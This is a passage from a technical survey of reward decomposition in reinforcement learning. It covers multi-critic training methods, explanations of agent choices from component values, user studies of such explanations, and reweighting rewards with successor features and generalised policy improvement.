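for non-negative weights. This is the mirror image of the error in own-best values, which are too high because each component picks its own action. Here the total is too low because each component picks its own critic. The error also compounds, since each target contains the estimate for the next state. A shortfall of 2 at every step, with γ = 0.99, would eventually lower the total by almost 200. SAC-D instead finds the critic with the lower total and takes all the component estimates from it, which in the example gives 10 and −4.

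### When the components' errors pull in different directions

Each output has its own prediction error, or loss. The gradient of a loss is the direction of parameter change that increases it fastest, so training steps the opposite way. With several losses, the ordinary step is opposite to the average gradient. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes gradients as conflicting when this step would increase at least one of the losses.

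If a network has two parameters, and the gradient is (4, 0) for the progress loss and (−1, 1) for the damage loss, the average gradient is (1.5, 0.5). A small step against the average gradient lowers each loss roughly in proportion to the inner product of the average with that loss's gradient. This inner product is 6 for progress and −1 for damage, so the progress estimate improves and the damage estimate gets worse.

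Their remedy, CAGrad, looks for the step d that does the most for whichever loss gains least, while staying close to the average gradient g₀:

maximise over d: min_i ⟨g_i, d⟩, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c ‖g₀‖

With c = 0.5, the value SAC-D uses, the best step in the example is about (0.94, 1.06). The inner products become 3.8 and 0.1, so both estimates improve. Liu and colleagues prove that for c below 1 the method still converges to a stationary point of the average loss, where its gradient is zero. CAGrad thus changes the training steps but not the objective, and the outputs are still trained to estimate same-policy values. The proof assumes fixed losses, but a critic's targets change as the critic and the actor learn.

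### The benchmark and the failure on Ant

MacGlashan and colleagues tested these choices on eight simulated control tasks, with ten training runs per task and previously published settings for SAC. A naive version, with component-wise minimums and no CAGrad, did significantly worse than SAC. SAC-D with CAGrad met their goal of adding the extra predictions without losing performance. It did slightly better than SAC overall, though its scores varied more. Much of its advantage came from a two-legged walker on an obstacle course, where it clearly beat SAC, and the researchers make no strong claim about when to expect such gains.

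SAC-D without CAGrad came close to SAC on most tasks but failed badly on Ant, a four-legged robot. Even an untrained Ant seldom falls in a way that ends the run, so the stored experience contains few endings. At an ending, every component's future return drops to zero at once, and the critic's predictions are far off. If it had predicted 300 for forward progress and −200 for control costs, the squared errors would add up to 130,000. A single critic that had predicted the sum, 100, would have a squared error of 10,000, because the two errors partly cancel. When the researchers changed the task so that runs never ended early, the gap between SAC-D and SAC shrank considerably. CAGrad also fixed most of the problem, because it gives less weight to a very large gradient that conflicts with the rest.

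This protection slows training considerably. On the obstacle course, SAC made 174 training steps per second and SAC-D made 142, but SAC-D with CAGrad made only 26 because CAGrad solves a small optimisation problem at every step. A faster solver might help, but a designer whose tasks have no rare, drastic endings may prefer to leave CAGrad out.

### Different scales and horizons

Reward components can differ greatly in size, frequency and noise. The standard example is an agent that receives both a game's score and a *curiosity reward* for reaching unfamiliar situations. In Random Network Distillation, introduced by Burda, Edwards and colleagues in 2018, the curiosity reward is the error of a network trained to predict the output of another network with fixed random parameters. The error is large in new situations and shrinks as they become familiar.

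The critic in that method has one head, or group of outputs, for the score and another for curiosity. The score head uses a discount of 0.999 and counts rewards only until the game ends. The curiosity head uses 0.99 and also counts rewards from later games, so that dying doesn't reduce the expected curiosity reward to zero. If the score head also counted later games, the agent could gain by collecting an easy reward near the start, dying, and collecting it again.

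Both heads evaluate the same policy but discount future rewards at different rates. Their sum correctly predicts the total of the two discounted returns, but it is no longer the value of any single reward under one discount, so the agent's preferences can change with distance. For example, an agent with discount factors of 0.999 for score and 0.99 for curiosity might be 100 steps from a fork where one branch gives 1 point of score and the other gives 2 units of curiosity reward. At that distance, the score is worth 0.90 and the curiosity reward 0.73. At the fork they are worth 1 and 2, so the agent takes the curiosity branch, which it had ranked lower 100 steps earlier.

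Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, built the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. Its predecessor, Never Give Up, had one network learn a whole family of policies, each with its own curiosity weight β and discount γ. Training could become unstable when the score and the curiosity reward differed in scale or sparseness, or when one was much noisier. Agent57 splits the value into two networks,

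Q(s, a) = Q_score(s, a) + β Q_curiosity(s, a)

and trains both towards the action with the highest sum, as drQ does. Within each policy of the family both networks share one discount, so the sum is exact.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues show that, under simple gradient descent, learning the two values in separate networks is equivalent to learning the single value. In practice, separate networks help because each can adapt to the scale and variance of its own reward, and they report much more stable training across a wide range of curiosity scales. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which builds on the same agent, gives preventing interference between the two gradients as the main reason for the split. Agent57 also learns which of its policies to use and trains on longer sequences, so its performance on the 57 games can't be attributed to the split alone.

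Separate networks help with learning each value, but the designer still has to find weights that suit the scales. MO-MPO, which Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces the weights with a limit on how far each component may pull the policy. It learns a value for each component under the current policy and then computes, for each component, an improved set of action probabilities:

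q_i(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp(Q_i(s, a) / η_i)

MO-MPO sets η_i so that q_i stays within a chosen distance ε_i of the current policy, measured by the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It then fits the new policy to all the q_i together. If two actions are equally likely, a limit of 0.02 lets a component shift them to about 60–40 at most, whether its values for them differ by 1 or by 1,000. Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies η_i by ten, so q_i stays the same. However, ε_i doesn't set how much one reward is worth relative to another, so a designer who knows that one collision is as bad as using ten units of battery can't express this directly.

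### One critic per reward group in robots

Researchers often train robot controllers with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Its critic estimates the value of each state, and the actor learns from the *advantage*, which is how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. Several recent systems sort their rewards into groups and give each group its own critic. They then divide each group's advantages by their standard deviation and add the results.

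The reported gains from using separate critics range from decisive to slight. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, used four critics to teach a humanoid to stand up from the ground, from a platform, against a wall and on a slope. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 94.2% to 99.8% of attempts, depending on the terrain, but never succeeded when trained with one critic. Ge, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CWI*, trained a full-size humanoid to walk while using its hands, with critics for walking, arm movement and natural style. Replacing the three critics with one raised the error in hand position from 42.9 to 55.5 mm but left the error in walking speed about the same. In *Embrace Collisions* (2025), which trained humanoids to make movements involving contact with the ground, a policy trained with a single critic learned much more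 slowly but eventually performed almost as well.

*Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (Elanjimattathil Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of poorly scaled rewards on a quadruped robot with an arm. The researchers multiplied either all the walking rewards or all the arm rewards by 5 or 10. With one critic, the robot learned only the task whose rewards were multiplied, but with three critics the scaling made no noticeable difference.

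They present this as robustness, which it is for a designer who is unsure of the right weights. It happens because dividing an advantage by its own standard deviation cancels any constant factor. But if the delivery robot trained this way, with its damage weight of 10 inside the reward, that weight would have no effect. The designer can apply weights after normalising, as Huang and colleagues do, but then the effective weight of component i is w_i/σ_i, where σ_i is the standard deviation, and this changes during training. As collisions become rarer, the collision component's σ_i shrinks and each remaining collision counts for more. The critics still estimate same-policy values correctly, but the actor no longer maximises their sum under the designer's weights.

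In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) warn against this loss of relative scale and instead divide all the advantages by one common number. Compared with ordinary PPO on 15 tasks, splitting the critic improved the final reward by an average of only 0.21%. The improvement rose to 9.5% when they also resolved conflicts between the components' gradients in the actor, though much of that average came from a single task, a running humanoid with extra style goals. On the 13 standard tasks, the improvement was 4.6%. The tasks differ from those in the other robot work, but the small effect of splitting the critic suggests that the larger gains reported there may owe more to the rebalanced advantages than to the separate values.

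Resolving conflicts in the actor also differs from using CAGrad in a critic. A critic can predict both progress and energy use accurately, so its conflicts concern only the parameters those predictions share. In the actor, conflicting reward components favor different behavior. When a penalty, such as one for high torque, opposes a task reward, Munn and colleagues remove the opposing part of the penalty's gradient. This gives the task a priority that it doesn't have in the weighted sum.

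*Critic Architecture Matters* (Yardımcı, 2026) shows how easily other factors can distort a comparison between one critic and two. A humanoid trained with two critics reached its targets in 6.5 simulation steps on average, against 22.6 for one trained with a single critic. But the test held the robot's fingers open, and the single-critic policy had trained with control of its fingers. When Yardımcı restored that control, the single-critic policy's time fell to 8.3 steps, which reduced the advantage of two critics from 3.5-fold to 1.3-fold. The two runs also differed in their update rule, training schedule and reward weights, so the remaining gap may be unrelated to the number of critics.

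### Language models trained without a critic

Much language-model training uses no critic, so there is no value estimate to split by reward component. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model writes several responses to one question. The advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. When there are several rewards, practitioners usually add them up before computing the advantage. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and rescales the sums over the whole batch.

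Suppose a model writes four responses, and each can earn 1 point for being correct and 1 point for being short. The table leaves out GDPO's final rescaling.

| Response | Correct | Short | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but long | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Wrong but short | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Wrong but short | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

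*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that adding the rewards before normalizing always gives the same signal to responses with the same total, and treats this as lost information. But a designer who weights the two rewards equally has declared the first three responses equally good, and GRPO treats them that way. GDPO gives the correct one a higher advantage because correct answers are rarer in this group. The designer would often want this, but it changes the priorities set by the equal weights. Liu and colleagues identify a problem that applies even to a plain sum. In a group of two, totals of 0 and 2 produce the same GRPO advantages as totals of 0 and 1, so a response that earns both rewards gets no more credit than one that earns a single reward.

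GDPO mostly did better than GRPO in experiments. A small model learning to call software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO, against 30.2% with GRPO, and used the correct format more often. Another small model, learning to solve mathematics problems within a length limit, scored 29.4% on the AIME competition with GDPO, against 23.1% with GRPO, and broke the limit less often. Under either method, adjusting the reward weights was a poor way to control what the model learned. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often a larger model's answers exceeded the limit, because shortness was so much easier to learn than correctness. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better.

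Neither method produces component values that can be reused. The rewards come from complete responses that the model has just written, so no estimate has to assume how a response will continue. The advantages apply only to those responses and aren't used after the update. They can't predict how long the answer to a new question will be, or which continuation would be best if the reward components were weighted differently.

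### Components that nobody labelled

The methods above assume that the environment reports each component separately. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, try to discover the components from the total reward alone. Their network predicts a probability distribution for each of two or three sub-returns and combines these into a distribution for the total return, treating the sub-returns as independent. Only the total has a training target, which the network could match by splitting the return equally among the sub-returns. To discourage this, the training objective includes a term that favors sub-returns whose best actions lead to different predictions of the total return.

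The method learned faster than Rainbow, a strong Atari agent, on the six games tested. In Seaquest, a submarine shoots sharks, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. One part came to track surfacing and rescues, and the other came to track shooting. When the researchers used only the shooting part to choose actions, the submarine soon ran out of oxygen. This makes sense because the training target assumes that the next action will be the best for the total, so the shooting value was learned on the assumption that the submarine would also surface.

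Other methods put different conditions on the sub-rewards. According to Lin and colleagues, earlier work by Grimm and Singh looks for sub-rewards that an agent can collect by pursuing them but won't collect by pursuing the others. Their method requires an environment that can be reset to any state. RD², a 2020 follow-up to the distributional method, looks for sub-rewards that each depend on few features of the state, with different features for each sub-reward.

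Such conditions can favour a sensible division, but the total reward doesn't determine one. Lin and colleagues call the sub-rewards arbitrary. Suppose turning left is worth 10 in total and turning right 9. One training run might split these values into 6 + 4 and 3 + 6, and another into 4 + 6 and 7 + 2. The agent turns left in both cases. If the designer then doubles the weight on the first part, the first run gives 16 for left and 12 for right, so the agent still turns left. The second gives 14 for left and 16 for right, so the agent turns right. The reward data provide no way to tell which choice is correct. In Seaquest, a person can watch the game and name the parts, but a name like "shooting" describes what a part mostly tracks, not how much one unit of it is worth.

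## Using component values to explain and diagnose behaviour

When the environment labels the reward components, the designer knows what each value refers to and can use the values to explain why the agent preferred one action to another. Juozapaitis and colleagues do this by subtraction. The *reward difference explanation* (RDX) for preferring action a₁ to action a₂ lists one difference for each component:

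Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = w_c [ Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂) ]

A positive difference is a reason for a₁ and a negative one is a reason against it. The differences add up to the gap between the two combined values. Suppose a delivery robot in another building takes a basement corridor instead of crossing a courtyard. The table gives its component values, already multiplied by their weights.

| Component | Corridor | Courtyard | Difference |
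|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 18 | 17 | +1 |
| Damage | −1 | −7 | +6 |
| Disturbance to people | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Energy | −10 | −3 | −7 |
| Lateness | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Combined value | 3 | 1 | +2 |

Such a list becomes hard to read with ten or more components. The *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX) keeps only the reasons that settle the choice. Its positive part is the smallest set of positive reasons that outweighs all the negative ones. A program can find this set by adding positive reasons from the largest down. The reasons against the corridor add up to 8. Damage alone gives 6, and damage with disturbance gives 9, so these two form the set.

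The negative set shows why both positive reasons are necessary. Without disturbance, the smaller of the two, the positive set is worth only 6. The negative set is the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs this remainder, and it contains only energy, at 7. The robot therefore took the corridor because it expected less damage and less disturbance there, and less damage alone would not have made up for the extra energy. Delivery and lateness do not appear in the explanation. If an action is better on every component, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty because there is no disadvantage to outweigh.

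The length of a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) depends on how finely the designer divides the reward. If the designer splits damage into damage to walls and damage to parcels, worth 3 each, the positive set needs three reasons instead of two, although the robot's preference is the same.

### Faults that the total hides

In CliffWorld, the combined values of the own-best agent showed that it preferred walking into a wall to taking the treasure, but not why. The component values showed that its treasure estimates were similar for all four actions, but that it also expected gold from the three that would not end the run.

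The bars for this agent correctly explain its choice, because they show the numbers it compared, but they mispredict what will happen next. Same-policy values can both explain the choice and predict what follows, to the extent that the estimates are accurate.

Component values can also show that an agent performs well for unexpected reasons. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the shaping rewards decided almost everything the successful drQ and Sarsa agents did, even though the designer added those rewards only to help the agents learn. In one state near the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the MSX for firing the main engine consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance to the pad.

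### Measuring influence

An RDX compares two actions, but a robot with continuous torques has no short list of alternatives. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure the *influence* of a component, meaning how much the agent's action would change if the designer removed that component from the reward. Measuring this exactly would require training a new agent without each component in turn. Their approximation asks instead how the removal would change the next small improvement to the current action ā:

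I_i(s) = λ ‖ ∇_a Q(s, ā) − ∇_a Q_¬i(s, ā) ‖

Here Q is the combined value, Q_¬i is the combined value without component i, and λ is the step size. The gradient ∇_a gives the direction in which changing the action raises the value fastest. Since Q and Q_¬i differ only by w_i Q_i, the formula simplifies to

I_i(s) = λ ‖ w_i ∇_a Q_i(s, ā) ‖

A component's influence is therefore how steeply its weighted value changes around the current action, regardless of how large that value is. For example, a walking robot might choose a throttle setting a, with weighted values of 100 for staying upright, 4a for progress and −a² for energy. At a = 1 the upright component has the largest value, but that value is 100 at every throttle setting, so its slope and influence are zero. The slopes for progress and energy are 4 and −2, so their influences are 4 and 2. Dividing each influence by the total gives *fractional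 influence*, which is two thirds for progress and one third for energy.

The approximation only covers actions close to the current one. For example, a damage component may be all that stops a robot from taking a very different action. If the damage estimate is flat around the current action, the component's measured influence is zero, even though removing it would change the robot's choice.

MacGlashan and colleagues plotted fractional influence over one run of the two-legged walker on its obstacle course. Forward progress had more influence than the penalty for falling except at two points, when the walker was about to fall into a pit and when it could not get past an obstacle. In the second case, the penalty made it prefer standing still to falling. They also tracked influence over ten training runs in Lunar Lander. The crash penalty mattered most at first and then declined, while the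 shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence. Juozapaitis and colleagues had noticed the same reliance on shaping rewards with different algorithms.

### Three repairs with SAC-D

MacGlashan and colleagues used SAC-D's component values to find and fix three problems. In Lunar Lander, they compared each component's predictions with the returns the agent then collected. All the predictions flattened at the end of a run. This was right for most components but wrong for the landing reward, whose discounted value should rise as the reward gets closer. The simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations stay constant until then, so the network had no information about how much time was left.

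A predictor of a lander's landing reward became more accurate when given an input that counts the steps since the lander stopped moving. Two versions of the predictor, one with this input and one without it, were trained on 2,000 runs and compared on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. With the input, the typical error fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation between predictions and actual returns rose from 0.52 to nearly 1. A single value estimate would have blended the landing error with the errors of eight other components, most of which the network predicted well.

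The crash component had a different fault. A crash can only cost points, but once the agent had learned to land, its crash predictions wavered around zero and were often positive. MacGlashan and colleagues capped the training target at zero,

y_crash = min(0, r_crash + γ Q_crash(s′, a′))

and added a penalty for positive predictions. The estimates then stayed negative, which made them easier to interpret, but the agent flew no better. The fault was also clearest when the researchers cut the stored experience from a million steps to 20,000, so it may matter less under ordinary settings.

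The third problem did affect behaviour. Early in training on the obstacle course, the walker learned to stand still. A walker that moves at random is much more likely to fall than to move forward, so the failure penalty had far more influence than forward progress, and the predictions for forward progress were close to zero. MacGlashan and colleagues started the failure weight at 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1, so that the walker could explore before falling carried a large penalty. Over ten runs, this significantly increased its progress during the first 200,000 training steps. SAC-D eventually learns to walk without this help, so the benefit was faster learning. Because the critic predicts unweighted components, the designer could change the weight during training without changing what each output has to predict for a given policy.

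### When the rewards will arrive

A component value gives an expected total but not its timing. With γ = 0.9, a damage value of −0.2 could mean a one-in-five chance of a collision now or an almost certain collision 15 steps later. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, recover the timing by splitting each component value into steps:

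Q_c(s, a; π) = Σ_h γʰ R_h,c(s, a; π)

R_h,c is the reward expected from component c h steps after the action, if the agent follows π. Comparing these forecasts for two actions gives an RDX for each future step. The forecasts must stop at some horizon H. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the value beyond the horizon is at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) in magnitude. For a horizon of 40 steps, this is 0.15 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9, but 67 out of a possible 100 when γ = 0.99. When γ is close to 1, the chart may therefore omit most of the rewards that explain the agent's choice.

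*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* addresses a related ambiguity by redefining the robot's actions. If several objects lie to the left of the gripper, the component values for "move left" don't show which one the robot is trying to grasp. The robot instead chooses a whole grasp at a particular spot, so each set of component values belongs to one object.

*GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which explains agents with altered images of the game, objects that reward decomposition requires designers to build the agent and its reward function specially for it. *TalkToAgent* (2025) reduces this work by having a language model rewrite the code for a single reward to return several named components, but someone still has to check that the components add up to the original reward. Ruggeri and colleagues' method also works on a policy that someone else has already trained.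 Values learned this way, after the policy is trained, can describe the consequences of the agent's actions, but the agent did not use them to choose those actions.

### Tests with people

The diagnoses above come from researchers examining their own agents, whereas the controlled studies have mostly tested people without training in AI. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues recruited 124 students, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. An agent played a simple strategy game in which it attacked one of four targets at each of 14 decision points. The students predicted each attack, then saw what the agent did. One group got no explanation, one saw bars for six reward components, one saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the output, and one saw both the bars and the maps.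 At the end, the students described how the agent made its decisions.

Students who saw both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. Neither alone led to a significant improvement over no explanation. But as a pooled group, the students who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, did significantly better than the rest.

The bars also helped some students find a real fault. The values for damage to friendly forts were strongly negative even for attacks on enemies, as if the agent would later hit its own side, though in play it seemed to do so only when it had no other option. This happened because the agent was trained with Sarsa, and its values still reflected the random attacks made during exploration. Eight students, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed this "paranoia".

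The results for prediction were much weaker. No group got better at predicting the agent over the 14 decisions. At three decision points, the students with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. The bars seemed to help when an enemy tank was present, though, because they showed that the agent gained more by attacking forts. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, also reports that students who saw the bars found the task significantly more mentally demanding than those who saw only saliency maps.

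Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether people could judge which of two reward components an agent prioritized, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. They tested 127 people on a driving simulation and 159 on Pac-Man. Some saw reward bars, and some saw *policy summaries*, short videos of the agent in important situations. Reward bars improved accuracy in both games, while choosing important situations instead of typical ones helped only in Pac-Man. Showing bars for important situations was no better overall than showing them for typical ones, and the bars didn't make people more confident or satisfied than the summaries did.

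The success of the bars is less impressive than it looks. These agents used own-best values, so the bars were not forecasts of what the agents would do. That matters little for a question about priorities, but in Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues had partly relied on the same values to decide which answers were correct. They also showed bars only for the chosen action, so participants could not tell whether a tall bar had affected the choice or would have been just as tall for every action. They suggest that reward bars may have suited the task too well.

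Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, paired bar charts of component values with videos of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action and then continued with its usual policy. In a driving study with 115 people, those who saw both the bars and the videos identified 64% of the agents' preferences correctly, compared with 45% for bars alone, 42% for videos alone and 31% for an ordinary summary. The difference between bars alone and videos alone was not significant. A second study, in which 49 people tried all three explanations, gave similar results, but 26 participants ranked the combination last.

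In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether 100 people could identify an agent's goal from an explanation. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, one each to eat dots, hunt ghosts, survive and lose a life quickly. One explanation split the agent's forecast by time, giving the total reward it expected at each of the next 40 steps, an approach related to *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024). With this explanation, people chose correctly 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the improvement over guessing came from the agent trained to lose a life quickly, because it alone expected negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. When people instead saw videos of the agent in similar situations, they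 chose correctly 53.0% of the time.

People also rated the reward forecasts lowest for clarity, and those who felt very confident in their answers were right only 35.5% of the time. Some participants found the instructions confusing, and each answered only four questions per explanation. The forecasts also didn't name any reward components, so the study is weak evidence against bars that name them.

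### Where the explanations stop

Component values are the agent's estimates, and MacGlashan and colleagues warn that people may mistake them for facts about the world. This risk is especially high with an RDX because half of it concerns an action the agent didn't take. A log of ordinary runs can show whether the robot predicted the corridor's rewards correctly, but it contains little evidence about the courtyard if the robot never goes there. In a simulator, the designer can force the rejected action, let the agent continue with its usual policy, and compare the resulting rewards with the estimates.

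Even accurate values explain a choice only in terms of the components that the designer supplied. If the robot mistakes a reflection on the lobby floor for an obstacle, the bars will show a large expected penalty for damage in the lobby, but they won't show that the reflection caused it. Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of the input influenced a choice, which may be why the students in Anderson and colleagues' study did best with both the maps and the bars.

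A component's name can also be misleading. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations*, a grasping robot chose a blue cube over a red one, with value differences of +0.54 for colour and −0.23 for shape. Both objects were cubes, so the shape difference cannot mean that one had the wrong shape. It may reflect the chance of a failed grasp, the objects the robot expects to pick up later, or an error in the estimate.

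## Changing the weights after training

After seeing why an agent prefers one action to another, a designer may want to change the weights on the reward components. If the component values are accurate, their re-weighted sum is the exact value of the agent's current policy under the new weights. An agent that chooses the action with the highest new total then does at least as well under those weights as it would by keeping its current policy. But it may do much worse than an agent trained on the new weights from the beginning.

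### A choice in two steps

Suppose a run lasts at most two steps and rewards are not discounted. At the start, the agent chooses between A and B. B ends the run with a reward of (7, 7), meaning 7 units of each of two components. A gives no reward but leads to a second choice, between rewards of (10, 0), (0, 12) and (8, 8).

An agent trained on weights (1, 0) takes A and then chooses the reward (10, 0). Under this policy, the values at the start are (10, 0) for A and (7, 7) for B. If the designer changes the weights to (0, 1), the weighted totals become 0 for A and 7 for B. Both totals are correct for the old policy, under which an agent that takes A collects none of the second component.

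The agent therefore takes B and gets 7. This is better than the 0 from its old policy, but it could have got 12 by taking A and then (0, 12). The estimate for A is too low because it is still based on the old second step, even though the agent would now choose (0, 12) there using its re-weighted values. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limitation for agents that store the future of only one policy. Re-weighting that future cannot change the order of events within it.

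Further learning fixes the problem. Once the agent has learned the values of its new policy, A is worth 12 and the agent takes it. In a longer task, each round of learning can change the policy again, so the agent may need many rounds to reach the best policy.

### Why the new choices are at least as good

Let π be the old policy, and let π′ be the policy that always takes the action with the highest re-weighted value. In any state, taking the action of π′ once and then following π has at least as high a re-weighted value as following π throughout, since the action of π was one of the options. The same is true in the next state, so following π′ for two steps before returning to π is at least as good as following it for one. Repeating the argument shows that following π′ to the end of the run is at least as good as following π. If the run has no end, the conclusion still holds, because discounting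 makes the contribution of the steps after the switch back to π as small as we like if the switch is late enough.

This is Richard Bellman's *policy improvement theorem*. The proof doesn't depend on the weights π was trained with, so the new weights can be any numbers, including negative ones.

The designer may also want to know whether raising one weight could reduce the total for that component. It cannot, if the old policy was optimal for the old weights w and the values are exact. Let ψ and ψ′ be the expected totals of all the components under the old and new policies, from the same state. The old policy is best for w, so w·ψ ≥ w·ψ′. By the theorem, w′·ψ′ ≥ w′·ψ for the new weights w′. Adding the two inequalities gives

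(w′ − w)·(ψ′ − ψ) ≥ 0

If one component's weight goes up and the other weights stay the same, that component's expected total rises or stays the same. The totals of the other components may fall.

Both results require accurate values for every action, including those the agent has seldom tried. With new weights, a mistaken estimate may send a robot across a courtyard it has always avoided. Raising a component's weight also magnifies the errors in its value. An error of 0.1 in the damage value changes the total by 1 when the damage weight is 10, and by 5 when it is 50.

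### Choosing among several stored policies

An agent that has stored several policies can consider more than one future after each action. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for doing this. For each policy, the agent learns *successor features*,

ψ(s, a; π) = E[ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ]

where φₜ is a list of numbers describing what happens at step t. If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, the value of the policy is w·ψ(s, a; π). Successor features are therefore same-policy component values. The name comes from Peter Dayan's *successor representation* of 1993, which predicts how often the agent will visit each state.

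The features can include things that had no weight during training. *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a commuter who stops for coffee on the way to work. One route has length 4, coffee rated 3 and food rated 5. With weights of −1.5 for length, 1 for coffee and 0 for food, the route is worth −3. When the commuter is hungry and the food weight rises to 1, it is worth 2. The commuter can calculate this without trying the route again, but only because the food rating was recorded while its weight was 0.

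If nobody tells the agent the new weights, it can estimate them from a sample of rewards by ordinary regression. This is usually much easier than learning new values, because the agent only has to predict the immediate reward.

*Generalised policy improvement* uses these values to choose actions. In every state, the agent computes the combined value of each action under each stored policy, and takes the action with the highest value found anywhere:

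π(s) = argmax_a max_i w·ψ(s, a; π_i)

It repeats the comparison at every step, so it may follow the advice of one policy now and of another later. Barreto and colleagues prove that if every combined value is within ε of the truth, then

Q(s, a; π) ≥ max_i Q(s, a; π_i) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

With exact values, the agent does at least as well from every state as the best of its stored policies. The proof resembles the one for a single policy, because the agent can always continue with whichever stored policy is best from its current state. If the values are off by up to ε, the agent may overrate one action by ε and underrate another by ε, so each choice can lose up to 2ε. Over the rest of the run, these discounted losses can add up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. Storing more policies does not increase this maximum loss.

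*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) notes that the theorem holds no matter how the agent obtains its values. But without successor features, the agent would have to re-evaluate every stored policy whenever the weights changed, and it could use that effort to learn the new task directly instead.

Suppose the agent in the two-step example also has a second policy, trained on weights (0, 1), which takes A and then (0, 12). Under those weights, A is worth 12 according to this policy, so the agent takes A and gets the 12 it missed before.

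The agent can also do better than either stored policy. Under weights (0.75, 0.25), A is worth 7.5 according to the first policy and B is worth 7, so the agent takes A. At the second choice, (10, 0) is worth 7.5 and (8, 8) is worth 8, so the agent takes (8, 8), which neither stored policy would do.

With both weights at one half, however, A is worth 5 if the agent then follows the first policy and 6 if it follows the second. B is worth 7, so the agent takes B, although A followed by (8, 8) would give 8. The agent would choose (8, 8) if it reached the second choice, but neither stored policy does, so no estimate at the start includes it. Storing a coverage set, which contains a best policy for every choice of non-negative weights, would prevent this.

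### How far from the best?

Barreto and colleagues also limit how much the agent can lose compared with the best policy for the new weights. If w_j are the weights on which stored policy j is optimal, and φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector, the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × ( φ_max min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε )

The agent is therefore sure to do well if it has already solved a task with similar weights, but this guarantee weakens quickly as the distance between the weights grows. Suppose the new weight vector and the longest feature vector both have length 1, and the values are exact. If the nearest trained weights are 0.1 away, the bound allows a loss of a fifth of the largest possible return. At a distance of 1, it allows a loss of twice that return, so it guarantees nothing. In practice, the loss may be much smaller.

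*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) extends this analysis by measuring the distance between two tasks as the largest difference between their rewards for any one action. Di Ventura and colleagues add a term for rewards that the features cannot reproduce exactly. For example, if a designer decides to penalise noise but no feature records it, no weights will represent the new reward, however many policies the agent has stored.

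A method called the *option keyboard* lets an agent get more reward from the same stored policies by varying the weights from state to state. In the two-step example, the agent could use (0, 1) at the start, which would lead it to choose A, and equal weights at the second choice, where it would take (8, 8). It would then get 8 from the same two policies that otherwise lead it to B. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) proves that its method finds stored policies that an agent can use in this way to produce the best behaviour for any non-negative weights. But before the designer can freely change the weights on the reward parts, the agent needs more training to learn which weights to use in each state.

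The guarantee for generalised policy improvement also assumes that a single agent makes all the choices. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, study teams, such as a city's traffic-signal controllers, in which each member recombines its own stored policies. They prove that the team can do worse than every policy in its library, even if each member's reward depends only on its own actions. Each member estimates its values as if its teammates will keep following their old policies, but they are changing theirs too. The team avoids this if all its members switch together to one jointly trained policy, but it then cannot give different members different goals.

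### Own-best values after a change

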